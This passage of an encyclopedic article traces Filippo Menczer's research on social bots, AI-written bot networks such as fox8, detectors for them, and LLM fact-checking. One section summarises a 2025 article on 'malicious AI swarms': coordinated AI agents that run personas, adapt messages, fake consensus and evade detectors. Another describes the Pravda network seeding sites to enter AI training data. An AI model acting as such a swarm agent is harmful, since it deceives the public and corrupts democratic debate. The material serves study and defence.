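In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, Botometer gave 6% a score above 0.5. These accounts posted 31% of the tweets linking to the articles. Among 961 of the most active spreaders, 33% scored above 0.5. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter, and they tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. Humans did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much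 as they retweeted other humans.

The 31% figure is uncertain because 6% of the sample is only about 55 accounts, and some of them may have been people. The difference between 6% and 33% is more reliable because errors that affected both groups equally would not eliminate it. It could still be misleading if Botometer mistook very active people for bots, which the 2017 study had found it sometimes did. Shao and colleagues tested for this and found no correlation between score and activity, which makes that explanation less likely, but they still relied on the classifier to tell bots from very active people.

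They also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network. Removing those with the highest bot scores first greatly reduced the spread of the articles, and the team concluded that curbing bots could be an effective remedy. But removing the most influential accounts worked even better, and most of those were unlikely to be bots. The simulation did not account for people finding the same articles elsewhere. The early activity of bots is consistent with their making stories go viral, but their operators may have chosen stories that were likely to spread anyway. The study did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's beliefs or vote.

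### The retracted paper on attention

The group had also studied why poor information might spread without bots. A 2012 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes a model in which people have limited attention and copy ideas from their contacts. In the model, a few ideas become hugely popular even though none is better than the others.

Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, including Flammini and Menczer, extended this approach in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2017. They gave each item a quality and simulated users who either posted something new or reshared an item from a short feed, with a preference for better items. When users post more or look at fewer items in their feeds, many good items vanish before others notice them, which weakens the correlation between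 quality and popularity.

Menczer and his coauthors next set the amount of information and attention in the model to match data from real social media. They concluded that low-quality items would be just as likely to go viral as high-quality ones, which seemed to explain why false stories did as well as accurate ones on Facebook. They later discovered an error in this analysis and retracted the paper in 2019. The error invalidated their claim that overload and limited attention were enough to explain the Facebook pattern, but it did not affect the general result that both weaken the advantage of high-quality items in the model. The 2018 bot study had cited the paper as background but did not use its results.

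### From data platform to research center

By 2012, when the paper *Truthy* was published, Truthy had become a general research tool. The group was using it to study social networks of all kinds, and users could browse memes and see how each had spread. In *Design and Prototyping of a Social Media Observatory*, McKelvey and Menczer described extensions to help researchers who found it hard to collect and analyze so much data.

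The result was the Observatory on Social Media, which Davis, Ciampaglia and colleagues presented in *OSoMe* in 2016. At that point it was a data platform coordinated by Indiana University's Network Science Institute. Its tools allowed people who could not write their own software to search and visualize more than 70 billion public tweets.

In 2019 the Observatory became a research center, with Menczer as its director. Its founding partners were the Media School, the Network Science Institute and the informatics school, where Menczer's group worked. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and media research, provided $3 million, and the university's contribution brought the initial funding to $6 million. The center brought data scientists and journalists together to study how media and technology affect society, and to build tools against online manipulation.

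## Directing the Observatory as AI-run accounts appear (2020–2026)

Most of Menczer's honors date from his time as director. In 2020, Indiana made him a Distinguished Professor and gave him its Bicentennial Medal for his contributions to the university. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, elected him a fellow the same year. In 2021, he received his Luddy professorship, and *Political Polarization on Twitter*, the group's 2011 study of retweets and mentions, won the Test of Time Award from the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM). According to Menczer's homepage, the AAAS named him one of the 471 fellows in its 2024 class, an honor for scientific and social achievement.

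In 2021, Wen Chen, Diogo Pacheco, Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer published a study in which they deployed politically neutral bots on Twitter to measure political bias. They found a conservative bias, which they attributed to other users' behavior, including abuse, and not to Twitter's algorithms.

Yang had worked on Botometer and earned his doctorate in informatics at Indiana. He served as the expert on social bots in the legal dispute between Twitter and Elon Musk, according to the Network Science Institute's *Kai-Cheng Yang*. After two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University, he became an assistant professor at Binghamton University, according to that university's *Kaicheng Yang*.

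### A botnet that used ChatGPT

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) described a botnet, a group of automated accounts under common control, that appeared to use ChatGPT to write its posts on Twitter. Until then, most evidence that people would use large language models (LLMs) to write such posts had come from predictions and laboratory experiments.

The operator's carelessness exposed the network. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT often replied with a standard refusal containing the phrase "as an AI language model", and some bots posted these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same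 three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of them. The researchers named this group "fox8" after one of the sites.

The three websites posed as news outlets, took all their articles from established publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023. The accounts were mostly more than seven years old. They posted selfies copied from other people's pages, promoted cryptocurrency, and mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions. Each followed about 13 of the others on average. Replies between two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as common as replies between two of the other accounts in the search.

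Yang and Menczer also categorized 1,205 of the tweets that revealed an AI author. In 81% of them, ChatGPT refused to write something harmful or hateful. This shows that the operator asked for such content, but not that most of the network's posts were hateful, because ordinary requests did not produce refusals.

Existing detectors performed poorly on the fox8 accounts. Botometer scored almost none of them above the middle of its scale. It was trained before ChatGPT existed, and each account looked fairly normal on its own. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave even the obvious refusals scores near zero. OpenAI's detector recognized the refusals, but its scores for the network's other tweets were spread across the whole range.

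Averaging the OpenAI scores over all of an account's tweets worked better. On an equal mix of fox8 accounts and human accounts, the method achieved an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and its maximum is 1.) The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 ordinary Twitter accounts, or 41%. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60 out of 100. Critics of Botometer had described the same problem with false positives.

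The study established that such a network existed in 2023 but could not show how common others were. Its search could find only operators whose accounts posted refusals, so a simple keyword filter would have hidden fox8 completely.

### Detection since 2023

OpenAI later withdrew its detector because it was unreliable. Meanwhile, AI-written posts on social media increased substantially after 2022, according to work by Sun and others cited in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). Menczer and Flammini coauthored the 2026 paper, which tried to detect AI-written posts where the earlier detectors had failed because social media posts are short and few realistic AI-written examples were available for training.

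The team took real discussions from Reddit and Telegram and had two openly available LLMs imitate the participants. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI-written messages in 17 languages. The researchers trained classifiers on some users and tested them on others. The best classifier scored an AI-written message above a human one 97% of the time.

The fox8 tweets were a harder test because none of the classifiers had trained on them. The best result for a single message was 72%, compared with 54–62% for existing detectors and 50% for guessing. But moderators usually want to assess whole accounts rather than single tweets. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's messages, the best classifier ranked a bot above a human 98.9% of the time, and still did so about 97% of the time with only 20 messages per account. Averaging helps because many of the errors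 on individual messages cancel out.

The 98.9% figure probably overstates how well the method would work on newer bots. The fox8 accounts used an early version of ChatGPT, and researchers knew about them only because they had exposed themselves. In the team's data, the larger of the two LLMs was harder to detect, as were both LLMs when given more of a user's past conversations. Accuracy was also much lower in Chinese. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use the classifiers to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment.

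The work soon led to a public tool, Botometer Blue, a version of Botometer for the social network Bluesky. The Observatory on Social Media announced it in October 2026 in *New OSoMe tools* (2026). Botometer Blue gives each account a bot score, based on profile information and a model similar to the one Botometer used on Twitter, and a "slop score", named after a slang term for low-quality AI content. The slop score estimates how closely the account's recent posts resemble those of AI-powered bots. The Observatory presents both scores as signals of automation, not final judgments. This caution is especially justified for the slop score, whose accuracy could differ on Bluesky because the underlying research used Reddit and Telegram for training and Twitter for its outside test.

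### Can AI judge the news?

LLMs might also help people recognize false information. Matthew DeVerna, a researcher at the Observatory, led an experiment that tested this. The first version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*, appeared in 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, in 2024 as *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*.

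The 2,159 American participants each saw 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. In each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false headlines they believe. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points and the equivalent measure for sharing by 9. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no significant effect on either measure.

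ChatGPT's mistakes explain part of this result. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about 13. Participants who had to see its answers were 13 points less likely than the control group to believe the true headlines it called false. They were also 9 points more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about, though there were only two of those. The human fact-checks worked mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, the ones ChatGPT labeled least accurately.

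The experiment therefore compared a source that was always right with one that was right about 21 of 40 headlines, so it does not show that people would ignore an equally accurate AI. DeVerna and colleagues collected the data on human fact-checks in 2024, about a year after the rest, because reviewers asked for them. DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT they had tested was already outdated. That version answered without searching the web, so it often lacked information about recent events. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to wrong or uncertain answers than of how often a newer model would give them.

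Yang and Menczer tested a simpler task, rating whole news sources. The study, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, began in 2023, and its 2025 version covers nine models:

- GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini from OpenAI
- three sizes of Llama 3.1 from Meta
- Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro from Google

The researchers gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sources and asked it to rate their credibility from 0 to 1, or say it did not know the source. They compared the answers with human experts' ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sources in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The models agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79, but their average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suspected that the models agreed because they had learned from similar text,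 which would make a second model's rating less informative than it seems.

Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sources, while smaller ones tended to guess. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar web address. Most models also favored left-leaning American sources relative to the expert ratings. The paper's abstract attributes this bias to all nine, but the detailed results show no significant bias for GPT-4 or o1-mini. Telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican usually moved its ratings in the expected direction, and having it answer as an independent brought them closest to the experts' ratings.

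These results assume that the experts' ratings are fair. They also describe models from 2024 working from memory, whereas an AI search engine can read a source's pages before judging it. Newer models may behave differently, but Yang and Menczer cautioned that greater general ability might not help, since GPT-3.5 had matched the experts as well as the newer models did on average.

### The warning about AI swarms

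Fox8 seems to have followed fixed rules and used ChatGPT only to write the text. Yang and Menczer expected later bots to make their own decisions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues considered what would happen if thousands of such bots worked together. Menczer was one of the article's 22 authors, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. The article later appeared in *Science*.

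The article defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

The argument starts from the limits that human labor put on earlier influence campaigns. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People had to run the accounts and could test only a limited number of messages. A swarm could run thousands of personas at once, test many versions of a message and adapt each to a particular community. It could also evade detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike.

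Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, which makes sense only if those others made up their own minds. One operator with a thousand accounts can make a single opinion look like the view of a thousand people. The researchers also predict coordinated harassment of journalists and politicians, and a retreat from public discussion as people stop trusting that strangers online are human.

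Some parts of a swarm already exist. In laboratory experiments, LLMs have changed people's deeply held beliefs. Deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or recordings, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' crawlers will collect them as training data. None of these examples meets the article's definition of a swarm. The authors forecast harm to democracy if platforms continue to reward engagement over authenticity.

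Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), by contrast, argued that fears about AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. The Russian campaign gives one reason to take that view seriously, since making posts easier to produce does not create more readers. An operator who publishes a thousand times as much may still reach the same small group of users, many of whom already agree. Fox8's accounts averaged only 74 followers each. Schroeder and colleagues note that the Russian campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure than votes. They expect swarms to overcome the lack of readers by joining communities and winning followers there. But this is the least tested step in their argument, because participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to give their attention, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

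The article's remedies aim to make manipulation more expensive, since the authors do not expect to prevent it entirely. Platforms would continuously look for accounts whose coordination is too unlikely to be a coincidence, and outsiders would audit the results. As with Truthy in 2010, this would not require anyone to decide which messages are true. Users could choose to label or hide posts that probably come from swarms. Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms and share evidence through an international network. Platforms would also stop paying for content spread by swarms and publish audited figures on bot traffic.

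Voluntary action by platforms may not be enough, because fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that bring them revenue. The authors therefore suggest financial penalties, such as excluding noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They acknowledge that governments could use such rules against platforms they dislike, and that genuine grassroots campaigns can also look coordinated.

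The swarms article also proposes having account holders prove that they are human. Yang and Menczer had already suggested in the fox8 paper that a platform might require an account to prove a post was authentic before showing it to a large audience. Identity checks can endanger dissidents and exclude people without documents, so the swarms article recommends methods that let verified users remain anonymous.

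### Free speech and the charge of censorship

In 2014, critics accused Truthy of threatening conservative speech, and similar accusations returned. The Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian conservative legal group, announced that it was investigating the Observatory for allegedly taking part in a "censorship-industrial complex". It demanded ten categories of records from the university, according to Just Security's *Academic Misinformation Researchers are Still Under Attack*. The article rejected the accusation and said that no such complex exists.

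In a statement titled "IU's Observatory on Social Media defends citizens from online manipulation – that's not censorship", the Observatory on Social Media (2025) argued that fake accounts can themselves silence people. When thousands of them flood a platform and its algorithms amplify their messages, they bury what real people post. The Observatory said the public has a right to know when this happens. This argument supports research and disclosure, but it leaves open what platforms should do with the accounts researchers identify, the question that starts most disputes about censorship.

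In November 2025, Menczer wrote on Bluesky that fighting disinformation and foreign influence campaigns was "necessary" to protect speech. He was responding to a *New York Times* report that France was increasing its efforts against disinformation as the United States withdrew. His two-sentence post did not say which measures he would support.

### The Observatory in 2026

Menczer co-signed the Observatory's 2024–2025 report as faculty director, and his homepage still listed him as its director in July 2026. Caitlin Watkins, the executive director, signed the opening letter of the 2025–2026 report alone, but the letter does not mention any change in his role. He no longer takes new doctoral students.

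The Observatory has lost two federal grants shortly before they were due to end, but the Knight Foundation has renewed its support. In her letter for OSoMe, Watkins wrote that funding was difficult, data was becoming harder to access and researchers were being targeted for their work.

Access to data has changed the most since the Truthy years. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their fox8 study or find similar networks. The Observatory's OSoMeNet tool, which maps how information spreads, now covers Bluesky, Mastodon, TikTok and an archive of older data, and added Threads in October 2026. But the available Threads data do not include reposts or replies. Truthy relied on retweets and mentions to find suspicious accounts, so a similar campaign would be much harder to detect on Threads.

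The October release also included a redesigned Fakey, a game that teaches players to recognize low-credibility news and records how they respond to it. A fourth tool, SimSoM NGen, simulates a social network so that researchers can study manipulation without experimenting on real users. They can change the recommendation algorithm, the moderation rules or the number of coordinated fake accounts, and see how this affects the simulated users' feeds. The Observatory developed it with two Swiss universities and made the code public. Researchers will still need data from real platforms to check whether the simulated users behave like people.
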